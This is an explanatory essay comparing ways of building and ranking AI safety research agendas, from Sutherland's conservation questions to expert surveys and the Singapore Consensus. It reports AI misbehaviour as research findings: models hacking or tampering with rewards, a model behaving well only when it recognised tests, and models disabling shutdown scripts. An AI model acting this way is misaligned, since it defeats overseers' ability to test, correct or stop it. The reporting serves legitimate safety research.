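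That argument against relying on a published list comes from some of the people who wrote one. Outsiders can use a list to choose what to work on, but a debate theorist can't learn from it that someone in another field has just solved half her problem. The founders also give other reasons for setting up a large organisation, including easier fundraising and better security for access to the most advanced models.

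### Collecting questions and voting on them

William Sutherland, a British conservation biologist, developed a way to build an agenda without starting from an argument. *One hundred questions of importance to the conservation of global biological diversity* (2009) describes how he and his colleagues collected 2,291 questions from 761 people. Participants shortened the list by email vote, and attendees at a two-day workshop then chose the final hundred.

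Sutherland's exercises have rules for what counts as a good question. A research team must be able to answer it with a realistic study, in a reasonable time and over a reasonable area. The answer must be factual, not depend on anyone's values, and fill an important gap in knowledge. General topics aren't allowed, nor are questions to which the answer is "it all depends". Participants should normally avoid yes-or-no questions. A question about an intervention must name the subject, the intervention and a measurable outcome. For example, "How much do unploughed field edges increase the number of skylarks on wheat farms?" satisfies these rules, while "Farming and birds" breaks several of them.

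Some of UK AISI's questions would need rewriting to meet these rules. One of the eight problems about human judges is whether more time to reflect helps or hurts "the alignment process". It has a subject (the judges) and an intervention (more time), but nobody can measure the alignment process as such. A Sutherland workshop might instead ask how much an extra ten minutes reduces judges' errors when judging computer code. The rules suit mathematics less well. UK AISI's list also includes finding a good definition of honesty, which isn't a question with a factual answer, but theorists may need the definition before they can prove anything.

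Collecting questions widely brings in problems that one team would never think of, because a park ranger and a fisheries minister know different things. The agenda also depends on who votes. In an earlier British exercise, published in 2006, representatives of organisations involved in policy chose the final hundred questions and preferred broad ones. Sutherland and his colleagues pointed out that scientists are usually better at answering narrow questions, so somebody might have to extract a narrow question from the broad one before research could begin. A vote can therefore leave much of steps two to four undone.

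The hundred questions also don't form a single argument. This matters less in conservation than it would for a safety case, because each answer can be useful by itself. Conservationists can use research on protecting skylarks even if nobody finds out how to protect coral. A safety case needs all of its parts, as DARPA's self-driving vehicle did, so an answer to one question may be worth little until people have answered the others.

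### One author's map of a field

An agenda can also come from one person who knows a field well. In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI governance concerns the laws, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. Few researchers worked on it full-time then. Dafoe divided the field into three parts: the technical landscape (what AI might be able to do, and when), the politics of AI within and between countries, and the institutions and values that an ideal system of governance would have.

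A single author can use terms consistently and show how distant parts of a subject are connected, which is hard for a workshop that has a hundred items to approve. But the reader then depends on one person's sense of what matters. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) praise Dafoe for stating in his preface that he focuses on extreme risks from advanced AI, though they think he could have explained why. A reader who cares more about biased hiring software can at least tell from that statement that the agenda leaves out much of what she needs.

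Dafoe later helped to map a narrower subject in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which is about AI that helps people and machines find ways to make one another better off. He and his colleagues say they are especially impressed by deep learning and by systems that learn from rewards, and that researchers with other backgrounds would see the subject differently. They recommend defining the subject by a precise problem, because otherwise its name could come to cover almost anything people consider good AI.

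Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how "near-term" and "long-term", the labels that many people used to divide research on AI and society, mix up four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they might be. Each is a matter of degree, so researchers can combine them in many ways. For example, neither label fits a study of how today's data-intensive software may slowly change people's expectations of privacy, because the technology is current but the effects are distant.

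Such labels can distort an agenda by hiding questions that fall between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the division may have led researchers to neglect the lasting effects of current systems and the effects of somewhat more advanced AI. The labels also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't require it to come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the risk already, which an agenda has to settle.

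Prunkl and Whittlestone give reasons and examples, but they don't measure how much research the labels prevented. Their advice is easy to follow, though. The phrase "effects in 2040 of the AI systems of 2020" is a few words longer than "long-term effects" and leaves much less room for misunderstanding.

### Do the answers add up?

A field can answer many good questions without understanding its subject much better. Allen Newell, a psychologist and AI pioneer, raised this objection in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), his commentary on the papers at a psychology symposium. He called the papers excellent but doubted that another 300 like them would produce a science of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were investigating and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel.

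In Newell's view, psychologists never settled these questions. For example, when people hear a different series of sounds in each ear, they find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the sounds in pairs. Psychologists had published hundreds of papers about this over 18 years, and another explanation had just appeared. Newell blamed two habits. Experimenters didn't know which method a person was using to do a task, so someone could always explain a result by a method that nobody had considered. They also took only a rough summary from earlier experiments, so a new result didn't have to fit the details of the old ones.

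Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out the whole task. They could choose one complex task, such as chess, and design all their studies to explain it. Or they could write a single program that performed many experimental tasks. His best example of studies that fitted together was Donald Dansereau's thesis on how people multiply numbers like 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau built a model with half a dozen or more unknown quantities, such as the time it takes to move a number into memory. He measured them in separate small experiments and put the results into the model to predict people's performance.

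Deriving questions from a safety case is quite similar to this. The argument takes the place of Dansereau's model, and each question should supply something the argument needs. Buhl and colleagues also include "side-claims", which state that a set of smaller claims is enough to establish the larger one. With side-claims, someone at least has the job of asking whether the answers together establish the larger claim.

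But the features that make the questions attractive to outsiders can bring Newell's problem back. UK AISI describes most of its theoretical problems as modular, meaning people can understand and work on each one without knowing the whole safety case. It thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists. If those theorists each adjust a problem to suit their own discipline, as happened with the question about human error, they may produce a hundred good papers that don't fit back into the safety case. Dansereau avoided this by running all the small experiments himself. A large programme would need someone to check, before the work starts, that each answer will come in a form that fits the safety case.

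Correct answers can also mislead when people combine them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about alignment research by AI systems, but it applies to human research too. Suppose three studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all three mislead is one in a thousand if the studies are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Three of the paper's four contributors had also worked on the debate sketch, so they are partly criticizing their own method.

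Dansereau could also compare his model's predictions with how people actually multiplied, so he could find out whether the pieces fit without harming anyone. A company can't safely check its safety case by releasing a dangerous AI system. Bowkis and colleagues therefore treat how to weigh related evidence as a research problem in its own right, and they think existing methods, including debate, don't have a good solution to it.

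## How is an agenda framed around practical problems?

An agenda can also start from the AI systems people already have, with no safety argument behind it. The author of a practically framed agenda looks for problems that researchers can work on now and whose solutions somebody would use. Four tests help to identify them:

1. The problem occurs in existing systems, or in a reasonable stand-in for future ones.
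2. Researchers could start an experiment on it now.
3. The results would show whether they were making progress.
4. A particular user, such as a hospital or an AI company, would adopt a solution.

Many problems pass only some of these tests. For example, researchers can measure progress on a benchmark precisely even if nobody wants the result.

### Research without a user

Kiri Wagstaff, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, complained in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) that this was normal in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Wagstaff looked at 152 papers from a leading 2011 conference. Of these, 148 included experiments, but only one interpreted the results in terms of the subject the data came from. Thirty-four used only artificial data or standard data sets from one public archive.

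The archive includes data on irises and mushrooms, and many researchers had competed to classify them more accurately. Wagstaff saw no sign that botanists or mycologists had noticed. The scores also didn't show what the errors would mean in practice. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%. DARPA's speech contests also ranked programs by a score, but DARPA had chosen the task because it wanted speech recognition.

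Wagstaff blamed publishing habits. Reviewers wanted a new algorithm or theoretical analysis, and they rarely asked what an improvement would do for anyone. One of her examples of better work was a system that detects when an unborn baby is short of oxygen. Its developers worked with doctors to build it. The system detected half of the cases early enough to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5%, and went on to clinical trials.

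She also proposed six "Impact Challenges", including $100 million saved through better decisions, a 50% reduction in cybersecurity break-ins, and a conflict between nations averted by good translation. An accountant could check the savings, but it is hard to see how anyone could check that translation averted a conflict, since that would require knowing what would have happened with a bad translation. The challenges make it clear who would benefit, but they don't specify an experiment that a researcher could start right away.

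### How reward hacking became an experiment

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were much better at suggesting experiments. At the time, a lot of public discussion about AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this could lead to vague speculation, and that it was usually more productive to study practical problems with existing methods. They described five, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

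- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects).
- It finds a way to earn its reward without cleaning (reward hacking).
- It has to learn from cheap, imperfect feedback because people can't check everything it does (scalable oversight).
- It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It uses habits from the office in a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

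Reward hacking is an example of how Amodei and colleagues turned a broad worry into a problem a student could work on. The worry is that a powerful system will do what its designers literally asked for, with terrible results. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. They then looked for general causes. One is that a designer can reward only what the robot's sensors report, which may differ from the state of the office. Another is that a good measure can become unreliable when a system optimizes for it. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain.

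Amodei and colleagues suggested an experiment based on the "delusion box", an existing idea for a simulated world in which a program can distort what it perceives. Suppose a robot has 100 minutes, five messes that take ten minutes each to clean, and a point for every minute in which it sees no mess. If it cleans first, it earns 50 points. If it shuts its eyes immediately, it earns 100. The experimenter records both the points and the number of messes left, so a robot with 100 points and five messes has clearly failed. Researchers can try remedies and see which ones get the robot to clean. Amodei and colleagues also wanted more natural versions, such as a physics simulation in which a program could alter the light around it.

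In 2016 the best examples of reward hacking came from programs that exploited glitches in video games. Reward hacking now occurs in leading language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites studies in which models trained to exploit fairly simple flaws in their rewards went on to worse behaviour, including tampering with the reward itself. The 2016 paper had listed tampering as a particularly difficult case.

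The experiments have become harder to design because the judge is now often a person, whose biases a model can learn to exploit. Messes in a simulated office are easy to count, but to find out whether a model is fooling its judges, experimenters need tasks where they know the right answer and the judges don't.

The 2016 list also had a gap that more experiments of this kind wouldn't fill. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong. That helps the designer, but it is little help when a public office has bought a system for the wrong purpose, or when a system's victims have nobody to complain to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for aspects the original framework didn't cover adequately.

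### Asking what developers will need

Dario Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which published its own list, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, in 2025. Other researchers often ask Anthropic's staff what they can work on today that AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe, and the list starts from that question. This builds the fourth test into the agenda. The part about future systems is difficult because nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet.

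One solution is to find a present situation with the same structure. For example, people may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this, researchers have trained GPT-4, a strong model for its time, on answers from the much weaker GPT-2. It is a bad sign for human supervision if GPT-4 only copies GPT-2's mistakes, but there is some hope if it does better than GPT-2. The experiment is cheap and has a clear score, though GPT-2's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

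Members of Anthropic's alignment science team each described problems they thought important, and the company then sorted these into categories such as evaluating capabilities, monitoring models and resisting attacks. Anthropic calls the result a "tasting menu" and says it isn't comprehensive. It also isn't a list of what the team is working on or will support, and many entries are problems that staff would like to see solved but don't have the capacity to take on.

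This way of collecting problems is quick, and it draws on people who know what goes wrong with the latest models. For example, according to one entry, tests of "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, often count how many forbidden questions the model answers. Anthropic would prefer to know whether the answers would help someone do harm. But the list is unranked and includes only problems that one company's team thought of.

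### A form with eight parts

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, part of the Pragmatic AI Safety series by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a colleague, includes only problems that suit machine learning experiments and that people can work on without making AI more capable in general. Every entry has the same eight parts, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward question. The parts are shown here for "power-averseness".

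| Part of the form | Entry for power-averseness |
|---|---|
| Problem | Get models to avoid gaining more power than they need |
| Motivation | Power helps with most goals, so a model with bad goals might take it from people permanently |
| Current work | Penalties and limits that the list's own writers were developing, and little else |
| Advanced work | Models that predict how much power a task requires before another model begins it |
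| Importance, neglectedness, tractability | Three dots, three dots, two dots |
| Effect of general AI progress on the problem | Probably makes it worse, because seeking power works better for a capable model |
| Effect of the work on general AI progress | Slows it slightly, by restricting what models can do |
| Criticisms | Armies won't want such models, and the drive for power may be impossible to overcome |

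The seventh part can change the problem itself. Hendrycks chose to work on honest AI, meaning models that state only what they believe, rather than the obvious alternative, truthful AI. A model also becomes more truthful by knowing more, so work on truthfulness could easily turn into ordinary work on making models smarter.

The ratings are less helpful because all four entries under "alignment" get three dots for importance and three for neglectedness, and only tractability varies. The criticisms are more informative, even though Hendrycks doesn't agree with all of them. One criticism of power-averseness is that few buyers would want a model that limits its own power. By the fourth test, that makes power-averseness a bad practical problem, although it could be a very important one.

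### The dispute over interpretability

Researchers have argued most openly about practical framing in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Training automatically sets the huge number of numerical connections in a neural network, so even its developers don't know how it arrives at an answer. The field's most ambitious goal has been to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this goal for work with a more direct use. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had already told interviewer Rob Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead.

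The team's main evidence was its own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. These tools split a model's internal activity into many parts, and researchers hope each part will match a concept people recognise. The team measured progress by how accurately the parts could be recombined to reproduce the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score was good for. When the team finally tried the tools on practical tasks, it predicted that classifiers built with them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The tools were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

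The Google DeepMind team now starts with a goal for future models and picks a "proxy task", a test on a current model that should track progress towards that goal. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a pattern linked to being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind admits that the subtraction could have caused some of the bad behaviour, though it doubts this.

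Researchers should also try the easiest method first. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. A team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown did, the model always complied, so the team did not have to examine its internal workings. The same remedy may not work on every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted shutdown.

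Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal opinion. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the overall picture can be wrong, whereas a proper debugger shows many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also worries that future models will look very different from present ones, and that developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

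He rejects the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers who think they have found a circuit (the part of a network that does a particular job) can test the claim by switching off everything else and seeing whether the model still does the job. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran this test on small models that predict computer code. They forced most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand, which made the circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark has only 12 parts and 9 connections.

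Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues found that it averages over the text so far, and predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The prediction was correct, and similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake. This is a fairly good response to Google DeepMind, which accepts a correct prediction of this kind as evidence of real understanding.

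Such models are difficult to scale. Gao and colleagues had trouble growing them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and say they are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the leading models. They checked three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. Gao hopes that an interpretable version of a small model will help researchers learn how to make the next size up.

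Much of the disagreement is over how to measure the quality of an explanation. Gao would judge an explanation by how faithfully it matches the network, but he concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Google DeepMind would judge an explanation by what people can do with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives one reason to prefer Google DeepMind's approach, which is that scores based only on internal measures may reveal little about the structure a model has learned.

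Readers of Gao's post raised arguments for both sides. One thought full understanding was impossible because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and asked why anyone would call partial understanding "ambitious". Another pointed out that training a model against a practical detector encourages the model to evade it. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

### Results since the dispute

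Both programmes have produced results in 2026. In the more ambitious one, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models each have a meaning people can identify. The same wasn't true of ordinary models, the kind people use.

Josh Engels and others at Google DeepMind found that many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from the stage of training in which it imitates example answers. They also built very simple AI agents that reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models. A developer could use either result straight away, but neither explains how a model works inside. The team has therefore moved some distance from what most people mean by interpretability, as it said it would.

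In November 2026, Barez and colleagues judged that ambitious work still gets its results mainly in small, controlled settings. They rated it low for use on large models and high for resisting deception, and rated pragmatic work high for use on large models and medium for resisting deception. The high rating for ambitious work is a forecast, because nobody yet has a complete explanation of a large model that could be tested against a deceptive one. After a year, pragmatic methods are clearly ahead on the models people use. Gao was arguing about models that don't exist yet, so this doesn't refute him.

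### Does practical framing favour the easy and the profitable?

Critics say that practical framing draws researchers towards whatever is easy to measure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when methods for looking inside a model have to compete on task scores with methods that don't look inside and need fewer resources, work that scores well survives whether or not anyone learned from it. Google DeepMind recognises a related danger that a lie detector that picks up only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and miss every clever lie.

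Still, the sparse autoencoder episode suggests that ambitious research has this problem too. A strong team spent months working on reconstruction scores, which were easy to measure, and the mushroom data occupied many more people in the same way. In both cases, asking who would use the result might have ended the work sooner. This is the best evidence for the reply that practical framing keeps research tied to feedback. However, it comes from the researchers' own accounts, and no one knows what the same people would have discovered with another year.

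Another criticism resembles Polanyi's argument that nobody can foresee the uses of basic science. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do, though it says this is hard to judge.

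Google DeepMind's own post contains a good counterexample to strict planning. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two without a clear goal. The team then found a pattern of internal activity associated with the model's role as an assistant, which suggested practical tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes the model harder to trick. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the team had chosen a test at the start. Its usual advice is to explore for about two weeks and then look for a practical test. Lindsey's team could wait longer because it had early access to new models, where there is nearly always something to find.

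The claim that practical work serves researchers' current employers is harder to assess. Google DeepMind's team says it has a lot of autonomy and denies that it changed direction to prove its worth to Google, but it would probably say this even if it weren't true. However, people outside the big companies had made similar arguments earlier, and some of this research is inconvenient for employers. For example, it would have been easier for Anthropic to announce a model with a misalignment rate of 0% than one with 8%.

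An agenda framed around practical problems is more likely to neglect problems that no employer wants to solve, such as how to keep a model from seeking power. Researchers can correct for this by framing the agenda around a different user's problems. For example, a regulator might want a test for power-seeking even if no company would pay for it.

Choosing a user doesn't help when the system doesn't exist yet. Future models may reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read, instead of words. Google DeepMind considers it extremely important to detect deception in such models, but finds the problem hard to study productively while nobody knows what they will look like. If a company releases one soon after inventing it, researchers who waited will have very little time to build a detector.

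## How are research areas ranked, and how far do the rankings hold?

Anyone who writes a research agenda soon has more items than a funder can pay for, so someone has to decide which come first. In AI safety, people have usually asked experts, either by having each one score the areas and calculating a ranking from the scores, or by having a group agree on a text. Three recent exercises cover both approaches, and two of them provide enough data to work out how much an area's position depends on one or two people.

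### A survey of 105 areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides technical research on making AI reliable and secure into 105 areas, grouped into 20 fields. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, led the work. The team took most of the areas from an earlier review of problems in language-model safety and revised them after talking to about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers to take the survey, starting with people whose papers were good examples of work in each area, and 53 took part.

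Each participant chose one or more fields they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
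- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress on the area's problems.

An area's score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the averages because they thought an area should do well on both. An area that averages 5 on one and 1 on the other scores 5, while an area that averages 3 on both scores 9.

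| Area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities models gain as they get larger | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing models for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of their situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
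| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Very few people rated the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities. Three rated its importance, and all gave it 5. Four rated its tractability, with an average of 4.25, so its score was 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of the three had given 4 for importance, the average would have been 4.67 and the score 19.83, which would have put the area third. The weapons tests would have dropped from second to fifth if one person had rated their importance one point lower.

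More ratings make a score steadier. The area in sixth place, finding dangerous abilities that a model has but doesn't show in tests, had 16 ratings on each question. If one person had rated its importance one point lower, its score would have fallen by 0.27 points and it would have dropped to seventh.

The top and bottom of the ranking are much further apart than the top few places are from each other. Loss landscape analysis, a branch of deep-learning theory, came last with a score of 4.67 from three people. If all three had given it an extra point on both questions, it would still have come only 64th. A funder can be fairly confident that the participants preferred testing dangerous abilities to this kind of theory, but can't conclude anything from the difference between first place and fifth.

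The ranking covers 76 areas. O'Brien and colleagues left out another 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either question, including every area in five fields: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. Privacy, for example, is missing because hardly any experts rated it, so its absence doesn't show that they consider it unimportant.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Feature and circuit analysis, the kind of interpretability research that Leo Gao defends, ranked 60th with an average importance of 3.43, but its seven ratings vary so widely that at least one must have been a 5 and at least one a 1. A funder who likes to take risks may prefer an area that divides experts this sharply to one that they all find fairly good.

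### Important areas that need more money

Eight areas averaged at least 4 for importance but at least a full point less for tractability. Their importance and tractability averages are in brackets:

- controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training (4.75, 2.75)
- securing the supply chain for hardware and software (4.57, 3.00)
- understanding how language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning (5.00, 3.50)
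- preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers (4.00, 2.75)
- encrypting weights and storing them securely (4.50, 3.25)
- confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and data while a computer is processing them (4.57, 3.43)
- detecting models or training data that someone has tampered with (4.00, 3.00)
- getting a model to reveal what it knows, even when it might say something else (4.25, 3.25)

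O'Brien and colleagues describe eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, and think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. "Not tractable" is a little strong, because only two of the eight have an average tractability rating below 3, which is neutral. One of the eight, understanding how models reason, is also 12th on the list of the 15 most promising areas. They say they limited that list to areas rated at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 fall short on tractability.

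The ranking depends heavily on the budget in the question. Ten million dollars would pay a good team to write tests for two years, but it would cover little of the cost of new security hardware for data centres. If the question had specified $500 million over ten years, some of these eight areas might have come near the top. The participants didn't answer that question, so a government with a large budget can use the list to find candidates but can't tell from it which one to fund first.

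The scale also doesn't measure how much harm an area would prevent. Suppose success in one area would cut the risk of severe harm by 10%, and success in another would cut it by 50%. Someone who considers both cuts significant could strongly agree with the importance statement for both areas and give each a 5.

### Two rankings from one workshop

In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues tried to capture such differences. Their agenda covers the security of advanced AI, in both technology and policy. Most of the organisers worked for Irregular, an AI security company, or RAND, a research organisation. They interviewed five senior experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society suggested more projects, rated the importance of each from 1 to 5, and discussed their reasons. Seven other experts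 later estimated how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched for existing work on each of the 68 projects.

The organisers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which they thought matched the wording of their scoring guide better. One rating of 5 therefore counts as much as ten ratings of 4. They ranked the projects once by average importance and once by cost-effectiveness, which they defined as:

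cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Effort" includes money and the difficulty of coordinating people. The extra 1 stands for the new project that a reader might start. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth group's project scores a quarter of what it would if nobody were. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4, for example, would score 2.5 instead of 10. This is a simple way to favour neglected work, but it counts a government programme and a small non-profit equally, and it includes only work that the researchers could find in public.

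| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for top-level security testing | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub of AI security guides and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

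The rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness are very different. By these scores, confidential computing is almost five times as important as the hub, but the hub is roughly a hundred times as cost-effective. Only two areas appear on both published top-ten lists: sharing information about threats and incidents, and the framework for AI agents. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* explains that the most cost-effective areas are mostly basic tools the field still lacks, while the most important tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A small foundation could reasonably start with the most cost-effective areas. A government that did the same would get a hub and a standard set of definitions, but no plan to deter theft by other countries.

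Gekker and colleagues also edited the lists after scoring. They merged three similar projects on sharing information into one area and filled the gap with the eleventh-place project from each list. On the importance list this was the framework for AI agents, which they were already covering, so the only addition was background checks for staff with access to sensitive AI. They kept the auditing protocols on the importance list but left them off the cost-effectiveness list, where they had the second-highest score. Merging was reasonable because it avoided three nearly identical chapters. But the published positions are partly editorial, so the scores in the appendix are a better guide to what the experts preferred.

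The scores depend heavily on individual ratings. The hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness, and the spread of its ratings shows that at least one person gave its importance a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its average would have dropped by at least 90/14, or 6.4 points, from 8.75 to about 2.3 at most, and the hub would have come sixth or lower. The same change would have moved the deterrence strategy from first to fifth or lower on importance. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. O'Brien and colleagues' scale is less sensitive to a few very high ratings, but it can't show that one area is ten times as important as another. A large panel could use the wider scale with less risk that one person's rating would determine which area ranked first.

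### Who stands to gain

*AI Security Priorities* recommends work that some of its contributors could make money from. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. The agenda recommends specifications for security testing and protocols for audits. Another contributor, Everett Smith, co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the agenda recommends a framework for managing the risks of agents.

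Gekker and colleagues disclose all this at the front of the agenda, and also that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers read the agenda. The reviewers knew about the commercial interests beforehand, and RAND asked them whether the method could favour the companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

The experts gave the ratings, which provides some further protection. However, staff from Irregular and RAND also drew up the first list of projects and found participants partly through their professional networks. A reviewer can check a formula for bias fairly easily, but it is much harder to know how 14 other people would have rated a list written by someone else.

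### Agreement without a ranking

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical AI safety research and agree on a text. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from several governments' AI safety institutes.

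*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a committee of eight scientists. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 33 governments, and on earlier agendas, including those of Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. All the participants received the draft and could comment in writing and in person. After several rounds of changes, the text was meant to contain points of broad consensus. Tegmark and colleagues don't report any vote or scores.

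The 2025 text has three parts. Risk assessment covers ways to measure the harm an AI system might do. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it, and check that it works as specified. Control covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong. Representatives of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that they intended the text to be a living document, and the organisers revised it a year later.

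More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), after a meeting in May 2026. It made societal resilience a fourth part, up from a short subsection on control the year before. The new part covers tracking how people use AI across society, responding to incidents, and building systems to identify AI agents and record their reputations. Casper and Mindermann say they made this change because the growing number of incidents shows that preventing harm isn't enough. For example, anyone can download some powerful models and remove their safeguards. Research on repairing software faster, or on screening orders for synthetic DNA, could still limit the damage when someone misuses such a model.

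This edition also sorts more than 30 priorities under seven policy headings. Those under cyber misuse include harder tests of what models can do, faster repair of software weaknesses, and shared reporting of incidents. The edition doesn't help a government that can fund only one of these to choose between them. It also doesn't show how strongly the contributors felt, so a topic that all of them considered essential looks the same as one that a few people wanted and nobody objected to. Casper and Mindermann admit that the contributors don't all agree on how to prioritise the research.

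Leaving out a ranking probably made it easier for people from rival companies and countries to put their names to the text. The text also contains advice that a score can't express. For instance, Casper and Mindermann say that the science on images of child sexual abuse is comparatively mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. A funder can conclude that more research isn't the first thing to pay for.

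### Who answers, and what they compare

O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only the fields they knew. Like the respondents to AAAI's survey, they may have favoured their own subjects, and because their answers were anonymous, nobody can check. Different people also rated different areas, so if researchers who test models are more optimistic than those who work on hardware security, testing will score higher even if both fields offer the same opportunities. But the few people who chose to rate deep-learning theory gave it some of the lowest scores, so self-interest can't explain all the results.

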